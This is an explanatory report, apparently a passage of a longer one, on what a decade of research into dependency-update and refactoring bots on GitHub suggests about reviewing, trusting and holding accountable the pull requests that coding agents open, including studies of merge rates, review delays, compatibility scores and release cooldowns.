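# Lessons from a decade of software bots for the accountability of coding agents

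## Pull requests, bots, agents and accountability

Software bots are programs that do routine jobs in a software project, such as updating outdated components, running tests or reminding people of unfinished work. From the mid-2010s, they spread through open source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose to change. Coding agents are newer programs that run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can write a whole code change from a short description of what someone wants. Both bots and agents propose changes that people must decide whether to accept. Researchers have spent about a decade studying how people treated the bots, and their findings are relevant to questions that agents now raise at a much larger scale: who answers for a change, who checked it, and whether people trusted the machine about as much as it deserved.

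Most of this history took place on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where projects keep their code. A project's repository consists of its files and the record of every change to them. Maintainers can accept or refuse changes to a project, and anyone else who wants to change it has to ask them.

### From opening to merge

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone with authority reviews and then merges or closes. For *Bots Coordinating Work in Open Source Software Projects*, Hukal, Berente and colleagues (2019) collected pull request discussions from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The discussions dated from June 2014, when Google opened the code to the public, to October 2017. The researchers read a random sample of 150 that involved bots to work out what each bot did.

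Suppose a programmer from outside a project wants to fix an error. She copies the repository, makes the change in her copy and opens a pull request, which anyone with an account can do by default on a public GitHub project. A bot first checks whether she has signed the contributor licence agreement, which sets the legal terms on which the project may use her code. If she has not, the pull request waits until she does. Another bot checks whether she is on a list of trusted developers. She is not, so the bot picks reviewers from the list.

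A reviewer then read the change. Other people could comment, but only someone on the list could move the pull request forward. The reviewer could ask for corrections, which the programmer added to the same pull request, and when satisfied typed the command "/approve". The bot confirmed that the approval came from a listed developer and triggered the tests. Automatically building and testing each proposed change is called continuous integration. Many projects do this as soon as a pull request opens, so that reviewers don't spend time on code that fails, but Kubernetes in those years ran its standard tests after review. If a test gave inconsistent results, the bot reran it until the results were consistent. The bot then scheduled the change for merging, following priorities the developers had set. Only this bot and a limited number of developers had permission to merge changes.

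The bots differed in how much power they held. One posted a link to an outside review tool when a discussion or a change grew past a set length, and developers could safely ignore it. Another checked licences and ran tests, and work could not continue until a change passed its checks. Bots were involved in 97% of the project's code changes in 2017, up from 28% in its first year. However, Kubernetes itself had chosen to run all the bots that Hukal and colleagues studied, and its maintainers had given them their power.

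A project can go further and use auto-merge, which merges a change without a human decision once it meets set conditions, usually passing tests. Auto-merge is attractive because people have limited time to read changes. Wessel (2022) cites earlier research in which the time maintainers spent reviewing affected both the volume of new contributions and the way newcomers joined a project. GitHub now sells its business customers a measure of the delay. *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (GitHub, 2026) describes separate timings for the wait until a first review, the time from first to final review, and the time from final review to merge. The first release covers only pull requests that a human opened and a human reviewed.

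### What separates a bot from an agent

A repository bot is a program that follows fixed rules to open, comment on, merge or close pull requests and issues (reports of faults or requests for features). Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, describe such tools as reacting to events or running at set times. Lambiase, Catolino and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations, Challenges, Best Practices, and Benefits for Bots and Conversational Agents*, reviewed 107 academic and practitioner works and use a wider definition, under which a bot is any system that supports users by automating specific processes, tasks or activities. It is reasonable to call a coding agent a bot in this sense, but doing so hides the difference on which the comparison depends. The bots in the older literature did small tasks. An earlier review of 83 studies, which Lambiase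 and colleagues summarise, found them mostly labelling changes, assigning reviewers and running simple analyses of code.

A coding agent is a system built on a language model that plans, writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. It works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of activity from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, in June 2026. The sample contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or nearly sixty calls a session on average. There was about one tool action per call, and users' instructions were sparse.

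A bot is therefore easier to predict than an agent. Someone who reads a bot's rules can predict what it will do, and a wrong rule will cause the same error each time until somebody fixes it. An agent makes open-ended judgements and may solve the same task differently on two occasions, so a run of good changes is weaker evidence about the next one than it would be for a bot, particularly if the next task is of another kind.

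Bots and agents also differ in how much they change. A bot that updates components may alter one version number in one file, so a reviewer knows where to look. An agent may fix an error, write tests and reorganise the surrounding code in a single pull request. On GitHub, about 87% of pull requests started by an agent change more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The gap is smaller than one might expect, but the number of files is a crude measure of how much a reviewer has to understand.

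Bots and agents also differ in who asked for their work. The operator of a bot or agent is the person or organisation that sets it running. When maintainers install a bot, they are its operators, or at least chose it, and they can switch it off. A stranger can also run a bot or agent on a public project whose maintainers never requested it. The maintainers then have to deal with its output, while someone else controls whether it keeps running.

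Finally, the account that submits the work does not always show that an agent produced it. Amplifying, which publishes an index of agents' work on public GitHub, lists Copilot's coding agent, Devin and Google's Jules among the agents that act through their own bot or workflow. Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor instead mark the work they produce. Other work carries no mark. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) notes that when OpenAI's Codex runs on a developer's own computer, the result appears under the developer's name. The agents a researcher finds also depend on which traces the researcher looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, and compared the result with a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. The two methods found almost entirely different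 populations of agents.

These properties can combine in different ways. For example, a simple rule-following bot can contribute uninvited under a human name, while an agent can use a labelled account to work on a task a maintainer assigned it.

### How common they are

*The power of bots* (Wessel and colleagues, 2018) sampled 351 popular GitHub projects and found bots in 93 of them, or 26%. The closest equivalent for agents is *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which searched for the traces that agents leave in commits and pull requests. Its first count, over 129,134 projects, gave an adoption rate between 15.85% and 22.60%. A recount for 21 February 2026, over 128,018 projects, gave 22.20% to 28.66%. These rates are not closely comparable with the 26% for bots, because the earlier study took only popular projects and the later one covered a much broader range. The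 speed of adoption is more striking, since agents of this kind had emerged only in the first half of 2025.

Pull request counts show a steeper climb. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly account of activity on its platform. In March 2026, 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft. In September the share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March number. These totals generally include both private and public repositories. Rojas adds that the share reflects who wrote the first draft, not how much of the final code an agent wrote, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

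Calculations from the same figures suggest that pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Some of that growth may well come from agents that left no trace.

Estimates from public repositories alone are lower and disagree with one another. Amplifying examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests in late November and found signs of an agent in 17.8%. Bots that update components opened another 7.4%. Its October estimate, which covers 32 programming languages, is 30.1%. Its weekly counts for individual agents should be treated with caution. The count for Jules drops to just nine pull requests while the accompanying text describes Jules as growing, which looks like a counting error.

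Agents are also much rarer in the code that other software depends on most. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, scanned 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages for explicit markers of AI involvement. The share of commits with such a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. In nearly all of the marked July commits, a person had declared an AI's assistance; agents appeared as authors in 0.41% of commits. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the year's findings, and more than half of the active repositories had none. The scan cannot detect undeclared use, so the true level is higher by an unknown amount. By contrast, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents throughout its sample of newly created projects, many of which consisted almost entirely of agents' work. A platform-wide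 average is therefore a poor guide to what the maintainers of any given project face.

### Responsibility and accountability

Here, responsibility means having a task to do, while accountability means an identifiable party's duty to explain a change to others who can question it and impose consequences. The definition of accountability follows Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which sought a way to test whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics alleged. Bovens describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

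An ordinary pull request fits this quite well. The contributor is the actor and the maintainers are the forum. They ask why she changed a line. If her answer is poor, they close the pull request and perhaps read her next one with more suspicion. Once they merge a pull request, they become actors themselves, answerable to the people who use the software.

When a bot is the contributor, it is responsible for the task in the thin sense that it did it. It cannot explain its choices beyond what its rules contain, and blocking its account does not punish it. If anybody is accountable, it is the operator, or the maintainer who merged the change. An agent complicates this because it can give fluent, lengthy replies to a reviewer's questions, and the exchange may look like the explanation that Bovens requires. But accountability also requires someone to bear the consequences, so the forum must know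 who the operator is.

Accountability can fail because there is no identifiable actor, as when an unlabelled agent works for an unknown operator. It can also fail because there is no forum. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 repositories and found that the most common pattern was a single developer both reviewing and modifying the agent's work. That developer may be careful and competent, but if they also started the agent, nobody else is in a position to question them before the merge.

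### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a contributor and how reliable that contributor is. Suppose a bot opens 100 pull requests, 5 of them faulty. Maintainers who ignore them all trust the bot too little and lose 95 good changes, while those who merge them all trust it too much and let in the 5 faulty ones. Reading all 100 to catch those 5 would take nearly seventeen hours at ten minutes each.

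Suppose further that all five faults are among the 20 pull requests that make large updates. Maintainers who know this can auto-merge the other 80 and read the 20, which takes a little over three hours and, if they read well, catches every fault. To do this they need to know where the bot fails, which the overall figure of 95% doesn't show. Maintainers can learn this fairly quickly from experience if the bot has fixed rules and one task. With an agent that takes on any task, it is harder to sort the safe pull requests from the risky ones, and the sorting may not stay accurate for long.

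Two teams with well-calibrated trust in a bot may still choose different review policies, because the consequences of a fault differ. If both correctly believe that 95 in 100 changes are sound, a team that maintains a game might merge them unread, while a team that maintains hospital software might read every line.

### What a merge records

Merge counts are an unreliable measure of trust or quality, because a merge shows only that a person or a rule let the change in. Auto-merge can accept a change that nobody has read, and passing tests show only that the change did not break anything the tests cover. In a sample of 268 merged pull requests by agents from July and August 2026, which left out small personal projects, Amplifying found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author.

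An approval is somewhat better evidence, since a person normally has to give it, but it doesn't show whether that person read the code, and approval records also have gaps. A lack of comments is just as hard to interpret. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 pull requests that Copilot wrote. Some of those changes may have been merged unread. In other cases a maintainer may have studied the code, found nothing to correct and merged it without comment, and the public record would look the same.

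## How maintainers handled updates from Greenkeeper and Dependabot

Most software relies on code that other people wrote. A dependency is software that a project needs to work, such as a library that sends email or connects to a database. Authors publish these libraries as packages on a registry, where anyone can download them. npm, the JavaScript registry, already held more than 350,000 packages in 2017. Each project keeps a file listing its dependencies and which version of each it uses. When an author releases a new version, someone on the project has to decide whether to update the version number in that file.

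Old versions of a dependency may have known security flaws, and a project that puts off updates for years may find it very hard to catch up. But a new version can break code that worked before. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) gives the example of a library for the MongoDB database whose format for specifying a sort order changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1. A program that used the old format could go wrong after the update even though nobody had changed its own code.

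### From a new release to a pull request

To update a dependency by hand, a programmer has to notice the release, change the version number, find the release notes and open a pull request. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* puts this at a few minutes per update, which adds up in a project with fifty dependencies.

An update bot watches the registry for new versions of a project's dependencies. When one appears, the bot creates a separate branch of the project's code, changes the version number there and opens a pull request. Continuous integration then installs the new version and runs the project's tests.

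Many packages use semantic versioning, in which a version number such as 2.3.4 has three parts. The author raises the first for incompatible changes, the second for new features and the third for fixes. A project can therefore accept a range of versions in advance, such as those from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0. According to its documentation, Greenkeeper, one of the first update bots, opened a pull request for a release outside the range. For a release inside the range, it ran the tests and opened an issue if they failed, because people who installed the project would already be receiving the new version.

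An update pull request brings in a whole release through one changed line that looks easy to review. The release can contain thousands of changed lines by authors the maintainers have never met, so a maintainer can read the whole pull request without reading any of the code it adds. This also complicates accountability, because the maintainers are answerable for the merge but have to ask the library's author, who took no part in the pull request, why a function changed.

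### Why maintainers left most Greenkeeper requests unmerged

Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 used Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when dependencies fell out of date, and 1,273 used neither. The Greenkeeper projects updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as the projects with neither tool. The projects with badges updated 1.4 times as often, even though a badge doesn't prepare the updates. Because maintainers chose their own tools, some of the difference may reflect the kind of project that installs one.

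Maintainers were much less keen on the individual pull requests. They merged 32% of those that continuous integration tested, counting open requests as unmerged, and 27% of those it did not test, so automatic tests made surprisingly little difference. About 24% of the tested updates failed. Even if every merged update had passed, maintainers would have merged only 42% of the passing updates.

Mirhosseini and Parnin gave two reasons why maintainers did not accept updates. The first, which later researchers call update suspicion, is the fear that an update will break working code. A single bad experience can cause it. One developer who had run into new bugs after an update asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" The second is notification fatigue, where people receive so many automatic requests that they start to ignore them all. Later researchers placed this within a broader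 theory of noise from bots.

The evidence for these reasons is fairly thin. The survey had 62 respondents, and only seven answered as Greenkeeper users. However, the project histories do support some suspicion of updates. The Greenkeeper projects recorded 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades, about one downgrade for every six upgrades, and the downgrades came two or three days later on average. Many developers had apparently updated, found a problem and gone back to the earlier version.

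A merge rate can also be low because developers sometimes publish several versions in quick succession. The developers of a library called request, for example, released one version and then corrected it twice within minutes. A bot that opens a pull request for each version will open three, of which at most one is worth merging, so a maintainer who ignores the other two is not showing distrust.

Greenkeeper's warnings were unreliable too. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied 93,196 issues that the bot opened when tests failed on a new dependency release within a project's accepted version range. These issues came from 9,632 projects and made up about half of all issues in those projects after Greenkeeper arrived. Bots, mostly Greenkeeper, posted 354,901 comments on them, while people posted 10,724.

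About a fifth of the human comments said the issue was a false alarm, meaning the tests had failed for some reason other than the update. Greenkeeper's attempts at repair are better evidence, since few people comment on an issue unless something annoys them. After a failure, the bot often restored the dependency's previous version and ran the tests again. The tests should then have passed, because the project was back in its earlier state, but they failed more than two-thirds of the time. When Rombaut and colleagues looked into these cases, they often found problems such as a misconfigured test environment. Maintainers thus had grounds to doubt both the updates and the warnings about them. People still closed most of the issues, but 17.7% remained open, and developers had not responded to 99% of those.

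### Why Dependabot appears to have done better

Dependabot started as an independent service and had its first pull request merged in April 2017. GitHub bought it in 2019 and launched a version built into its platform in June 2020. Dependabot's version updates service proposes the newest release of each dependency, and its security updates service replaces versions that have known vulnerabilities.

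Maintainers were more receptive to Dependabot's security updates than to Greenkeeper's pull requests. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues found that maintainers of JavaScript projects merged 65.42% of these updates, usually within a day. Dependabot itself closed 94% of the rest, often because a newer version had come out, so people rarely refused one.

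*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of version updates. It covers 502,752 regular Dependabot pull requests from 1,823 projects, along with about 37,000 security requests and a survey of 131 developers. Maintainers merged 70.13% of the regular requests, counting open ones as unmerged. Half of those merges came within about four hours of the request.

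The Greenkeeper and Dependabot figures come from projects selected in different ways, so they do not show that trust in update bots doubled. He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot requests, so their 70% describes projects that had already found some use for the bot. A team that installed Dependabot, ignored a hundred requests and removed it would not appear in their data. Mirhosseini and Parnin initially selected Greenkeeper projects that had received at least one request, whether or not anyone merged it.

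A sample chosen differently gave less favorable results. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (Erlenhov et al., 2022) examined 93 projects and five update bots, including Greenkeeper and Dependabot. Maintainers merged most of the pull requests from only one bot, Renovate (about 76%), and just 17% of those from Depfu. Across GitHub, people also merge bots' pull requests less often than other people's.

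Among the projects He and colleagues studied, security requests had a slightly higher merge rate than regular ones, between 74% and 76% with open requests counted as unmerged. They also took longer on average, even though 73% of the survey respondents said they gave such requests higher priority. Some vulnerabilities may not matter to a particular project, for example when they affect a development tool that never reaches users.

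### Whether dependencies became more current

Merging requests is only useful if it keeps dependencies up to date. He and colleagues measured this with technical lag, which for one dependency is the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest version. A project's lag is the average over its direct dependencies:

technical lag = average of max(0, release date of newest version − release date of version in use)

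Suppose a project has three dependencies. One is current, and the other two use versions released 30 and 60 days before the newest ones. The project's technical lag is 30 days. A dependency's lag counts as zero if the version in use was released after the version with the highest number.

In 613 npm projects, mean technical lag fell from 48.99 days when they adopted Dependabot to 25.38 days three months later, and the median fell from 13.96 days to 3.62. However, the mean had already fallen from 73.68 to 48.99 days in the three months before adoption, a slightly larger drop. A simple comparison of before and after therefore doesn't show that Dependabot caused the improvement.

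He and colleagues dealt with this by fitting one trend to the period before adoption and another to the period after, then measuring the gap between them at adoption. They found a sudden drop of about 31 days. This is better evidence that the bot helped, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A team that installed Dependabot during a general clean-up and updated everything by hand the same week would show much the same drop.

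### Compatibility scores

Dependabot also had a compatibility score, which could have made maintainers less suspicious of updates. The score is the percentage of test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. If 200 test runs covered the move from version 1.2 to 1.3 of a library and 190 passed, the score would be 95%. Maintainers could use the score to decide how much to trust each update.

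However, only 3.4% of the pull requests had a score. He and colleagues also checked 1,629 possible updates among 20 of the most popular npm packages and found no score for 98.5% of them. There was often too little data to calculate one. Of roughly 167,000 combinations of old and new versions, fewer than 1,000 had more than 50 test results. But some updates with plenty of results also lacked scores, and Dependabot's maintainers declined to explain why.

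When a score was available, maintainers merged high-scoring requests more often. They merged 30.20% of requests with a score below 80% and 84.43% of those with a score from 95% up to 100%, again counting open requests as unmerged. The correlation between score and merge rate was weak, at 0.37. Maintainers may also never have looked at the score and instead seen their own tests fail on the same bad updates. Many respondents had no opinion on whether scores were often available, and one frequent user had not known they existed.

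### Merging when the tests pass

Without useful scores, maintainers relied on their own tests. Many merged an update quickly if the tests passed. Otherwise, they made the update by hand and often left Dependabot to close its pull request afterwards. One developer told He and colleagues, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". Others treated the pull requests only as notifications and made every update themselves.

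It is hard to say how common each habit was. About 85% of respondents agreed that they responded fast to a request "if it can be safely merged", but they had to decide for themselves what "safely" meant. They cannot all have relied on passing tests, because almost 29% of the Dependabot requests had no test result.

Maintainers' trust in updates they haven't read can be well calibrated to the risk that an update will break something. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates would break a project and that its tests catch 8 of them. If the maintainers merge every update that passes, they let in 2 faulty updates among 92. That may be sensible if they can undo a bad update in a few minutes. Several respondents said that Dependabot worked well only with good tests, which suggests they understood that their trust depended on the tests.

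Tests still miss problems, particularly in rarely used features. One developer in Mirhosseini and Parnin's survey updated an email library and found that the new version no longer included default settings for services such as Gmail. The study by He and colleagues did not measure how many merged updates later caused problems, so its merge rate cannot show whether those updates were safe to merge.

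Passing tests are very weak evidence that a release is free of malicious code. Tests check whether the project still does what its programmers expect, so a release that steals passwords but otherwise works normally can pass them all. One respondent, who described merging about 60 updates a day, admitted to not knowing whether hackers had published some of them. Where malicious code is concerned, merging an update because the tests pass does amount to approving it unread, however good the tests are.

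GitHub justified removing auto-merge from Dependabot by saying it could spread a malicious package quickly, and advised people to verify every dependency before merging (Erlenhov et al.). Many users found this unhelpful. Third-party tools still merged 8.17% of the pull requests in He and colleagues' data, and 19 of the 84 respondents whose wishes they classified asked for auto-merge. One said that it "basically already happens when I merge such PRs".

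That remark is a good objection to GitHub's policy. Requiring a click puts a person's name on the merge but does not make anyone read the release. Some respondents thought a central authority should check releases instead, and He and colleagues agree that the job belongs to the registries, since individual developers usually lack the time and expertise. Until someone does that job, the maintainer who clicks remains accountable for code they could not realistically have checked.

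### How projects quietened, replaced and dropped the bots

Maintainers also responded to the volume of pull requests by changing the bots' settings. The median project in He and colleagues' sample had received 204 Dependabot requests. Of the 1,823 projects, 336 lengthened the interval between checks for new versions. When projects changed the limit on open requests more than 90 days after adoption, they lowered it 62.5% of the time. About half of the survey respondents said they had configured the bot to be less noisy.

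However, only 31% of respondents agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. More than half of the configurations still had the bot check daily. Both results come from projects that had merged at least ten requests, so they probably understate how many people found the bot a nuisance.

The feature respondents wanted most was grouping, in which the bot puts several updates into one pull request. Neighbourhoodie (2025), the company behind Greenkeeper, recalls an early redesign that reduced the number of requests. Dependabot gained grouping later. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) describes how GCToolkit, a Java project, replaced daily requests for single updates with a monthly batch for each type of package. This reduces interruptions, but one approval covers several releases, and if the tests fail, someone has to find out which release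 caused the failure.

A study by He and colleagues found that 206 of the 1,823 projects (11.3%) had dropped Dependabot. Only 27 explained why. Nine mentioned notification fatigue, seven the lack of grouped updates, seven poor support for their package managers, and three the lack of auto-merge. The decisions were not all independent, since 26 of the departures in one month came from Octokit, GitHub's own set of libraries for connecting programs to its platform.

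Most projects that dropped a bot did not return to manual updates. Of the 206 projects, 141 moved to another automatic method, and 122 of those chose Renovate, which offered both grouping and auto-merge. Erlenhov et al. likewise found that 72 of their 93 projects had tried at least two update bots. Maintainers seem to have objected to how a particular bot behaved rather than to automatic updates. Switching was also easy, because the bots did nearly the same job and left little behind except version numbers.

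Greenkeeper shut down on 3 June 2020, two days after GitHub released the built-in Dependabot. In a closing notice, Greenkeeper's team explained that competitors had appeared, that updates had become part of larger platforms, and that the team needed a bigger partner. The team invited users to move to Snyk, a security company with its own update service. Greenkeeper removed its open issues and pull requests from projects that moved. It left them open in other projects because the team could not know whether anyone still wanted to merge them. The bot would no longer update or close those pull requests, so maintainers had to deal with them.

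### Why delaying updates became a safeguard

For most of this period, researchers and toolmakers treated a fast update as a good one. This changed as attackers learned to spread malicious code through new releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. These packages had a combined total of more than two billion downloads a week. The altered code redirected cryptocurrency payments and was available for roughly two hours before npm removed it.

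Two hours is long enough for an update bot to find the new version and open a pull request. Half of the regular merges in He and colleagues' data came within about four hours, so a fast team could easily have merged such a release before anyone reported the problem. A project may even run malicious code without merging it, because continuous integration installs the new version to test it. GitHub also recommends disabling, where possible, the scripts that packages run during installation.

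A cooldown is a deliberate wait between a release and the bot's pull request. Renovate introduced one in 2019 because authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours, and a project that had already adopted it might then fail to build. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) announced an optional cooldown for Dependabot and listed less noise among its benefits. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default. Dependabot still opens pull requests for security updates immediately, because a delay would leave a known flaw in place.

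A cooldown before updating works because it gives security researchers and automatic scanners time to look for malicious code in a release, and projects that update sooner may notice something wrong. GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have kept out most of the malicious versions that registries removed quickly. A cooldown would do little against code that lies dormant for months, or against an author who sabotages their own library.

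Waiting a few days before merging would not work as well for coding agents' pull requests. A popular library's new release goes to thousands of projects at once, so one project may find a problem before others merge the update. An agent usually writes a change for one project, and if the maintainers leave its pull request open for three days, nobody else is likely to examine it. Compatibility scores would be less useful too, because no other project has tested the change.

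Few projects adopted cooldowns at first. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories with a working Dependabot configuration between July 2025 and April 2026, and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown. These tended to be busier projects, with a median of 54 Dependabot requests in the period, compared with 19 for the rest. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests, but the study does not establish that the attack caused them.

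Tanaka and colleagues could identify a motive for 92 adoptions of cooldowns, and security was a motive in 83 of them. Only six were meant purely to reduce maintenance work. But 43 of the adoptions followed a warning from a linter, a program that scans files for known problems, so some maintainers may have been clearing a warning rather than thinking through the risk. Most chose a simple setting, and 64.3% of the package types with a general delay had one of seven days. No project gave up cooldowns entirely. Three repositories belonging to Homebrew, a tool for installing software, removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening requests, and later restored them.

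Tanaka and colleagues did not test whether cooldowns prevent attacks or claim that seven days is the best delay. A longer delay gives others more time to find malicious code, but it also postpones ordinary fixes that aren't labelled as security updates. The new default will make maintainers' own views harder to study, because a project can now have a three-day cooldown that none of its maintainers chose.

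## The Refactoring-Bot trial and the missing reviewer

Someone still has to review a bot's pull requests, however well the bot times them. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that liked its bot but had given nobody the job of reviewing its work.

Refactoring means improving the internal structure of code without changing what the program does. In the trial, a scanning tool looked for code smells, which are passages that work but are poorly structured. Refactoring-Bot corrected a few simple ones, for example by deleting old code that programmers had turned into comments, and opened a pull request for each correction.

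### Forty-one days with the bot

The team was 11 bachelor's students extending an existing program of about 18,000 lines. They knew the contributor was a bot, although it had a profile picture and the name Samantha Bo. For the first 11 days, it opened one pull request each afternoon, and only two students interacted with it. Wyrich and colleagues interviewed both and changed the schedule partly on their advice. For the remaining 30 days, the bot worked only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the team met. It could open a pull request every half hour, unless four of its earlier ones were still open.

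That limit nearly stopped the bot. Four pull requests were already waiting when the new schedule began, and the bot opened only three more by the end of the trial. Of its 14 pull requests, the students merged ten, left four open and refused none. The merge rate was 71%, counting open requests as unmerged.

The students kept two of the four pull requests open as reminders of faults they could not fix quickly. In each, the bot had proposed deleting an input that the code never used, but the students realised that the code should have been using it. Merging the pull requests would have removed visible signs of the faults.

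In final interviews, nine students said they were as critical of the bot as of their teammates. An earlier experiment on a programmers' question site, by contrast, had found a bias against answers from a labelled bot. The students did look for different faults in the bot's changes, mainly logical errors, because the bot did not know what the code was for. How closely they read depended on their past experience with the contributor, whether human or bot.

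The evidence for this seemingly sensible trust calibration is what the students said about themselves. Wyrich and colleagues did not measure how carefully anyone read either kind of change. They had also introduced the bot themselves, which may have encouraged polite answers.

The students saw a danger that, after a long run of simple changes, the bot might propose something riskier that nobody would review properly. Wyrich and colleagues suggest that bots which regularly propose very similar changes could cause "review blindness". The trial was too short to test this, and all the changes were simple.

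The concern applies more strongly to coding agents, because their past changes are a less reliable guide to the next one. An agent can correct a comment in one pull request and rewrite the login system in the next, while the reviewer sees the same account name and the same long record of merges.

### Why nobody in particular reviewed the changes

All the students wanted to use the bot in a future project, but few felt responsible for reviewing its work. Six of the nine said they relied on a few teammates who already reviewed most of the team's pull requests. The students also put their own tasks first, and some were afraid that merging anything into the main version of the code would break it.

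Human team members also had trouble finding reviewers, but they could approach a teammate and keep asking, and keeping a colleague waiting is awkward. The bot could only open a pull request and wait, and ignoring it had no immediate consequences for anyone.

The result was an ownership gap, meaning that no particular person saw reviewing or maintaining a change as their job. Wyrich and colleagues suggest that it may stem from diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others present could act instead.

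To see how this can leave a pull request without a reviewer, suppose the only possible reviewer is a student who would review it within a day 90% of the time. Then suppose there are ten possible reviewers instead, and each leaves the work to the others so often that they review it within a day only 10% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reviews it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which is lower than the 90% chance with one reviewer.

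By far the students' most frequent request was to make one or more people responsible for the bot's pull requests. Some suggested that the bot assign a reviewer, ideally someone who knew that part of the code or had written the code smell. Several expected the problem to be smaller in a professional team. One said, "Later, in professional life, I am sure someone will take care of it." Six students had made a similar assumption about their own team.

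### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Wyrich and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of responsibility might be specific to students. A later experiment at Meta suggests otherwise. Programmers there can ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that this slowed reviews because each member expected someone else to do the work.

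Researchers randomly divided 12,500 programmers into two equal groups. When someone in one group assigned only a team to review a change, software also assigned one of the three people it rated as the best reviewers. This group's changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each one. One developer worried that these assignments would take time away from other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer.

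Because Meta assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that naming a person speeds up review, even among professionals. It is weaker evidence about quality, since Rigby and colleagues measured how long reviewers looked at a change, not how many faults they found. The changes also came from colleagues, who, unlike a bot, could chase a slow reviewer.

The software's choice of reviewer also matters. In another trial at Meta, with 28,000 programmers, the software moved less busy reviewers up its list of suggestions. Programmers then chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30%, and often looked further down the list for someone more experienced. Naming a reviewer can establish who is responsible for a review, but it doesn't give a project more people who can do it.

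### Bots and people across GitHub

The student trial could not show whether bots wait longer in general. Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues therefore compared bot and human pull requests in *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (2021), using 20.6 million GitHub pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020. Their data had an unexplained gap of about six months. They identified bots from account names, an existing list and manual checks of very active accounts. Just 4,654 bot accounts had opened about a third of the pull requests.

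| | Opened by people | Opened by bots |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, counting open requests as unmerged | 72.53% | 37.38% |
| Average time to first human response | 13 minutes | 12.3 hours |
| Average time until a person merged it | 14 minutes | 10.09 hours |
| Received a human comment | 23.36% | 2.22% |

A response here means a comment on the pull request or its closing. Bots' pull requests added about 673 lines on average and people's added 4,280, so the size of the changes does not explain the delay. Bots' pull requests waited only 12 seconds on average when a bot merged them, so the long waits occurred where a person had to act.

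The difference in waiting times looks enormous, but the effect sizes are small. Wyrich and colleagues used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values:

d = (average for bots − average for people) / standard deviation

The value was 0.13 for the time until a merge and 0.06 for the time until a first response, both below the value of about 0.2 that counts as small by convention. Waiting times varied so much within each group that whether a bot had opened a pull request was of little use in predicting its wait. The differences were statistically significant, but with millions of pull requests even a tiny difference will be.

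The reported average response time of 13 minutes for human pull requests may be a median rather than a mean. If even one in a hundred of those pull requests had waited a full day for a response, those waits alone would have pushed the mean above 14 minutes, but they would barely have affected the median.

The comparison also doesn't show that maintainers neglected pull requests because bots opened them. Most of the bots' requests updated dependencies, while people's were more varied and perhaps more urgent. Many of the people probably worked on their own projects and merged their own changes within minutes. Bots also close some of their own obsolete requests, which lowers their merge rate. Wyrich and colleagues accept that they can describe the differences but not explain them. A fairer test would compare bots' and people's requests for similar changes to the same projects.

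### How 37% and 70% can both be right

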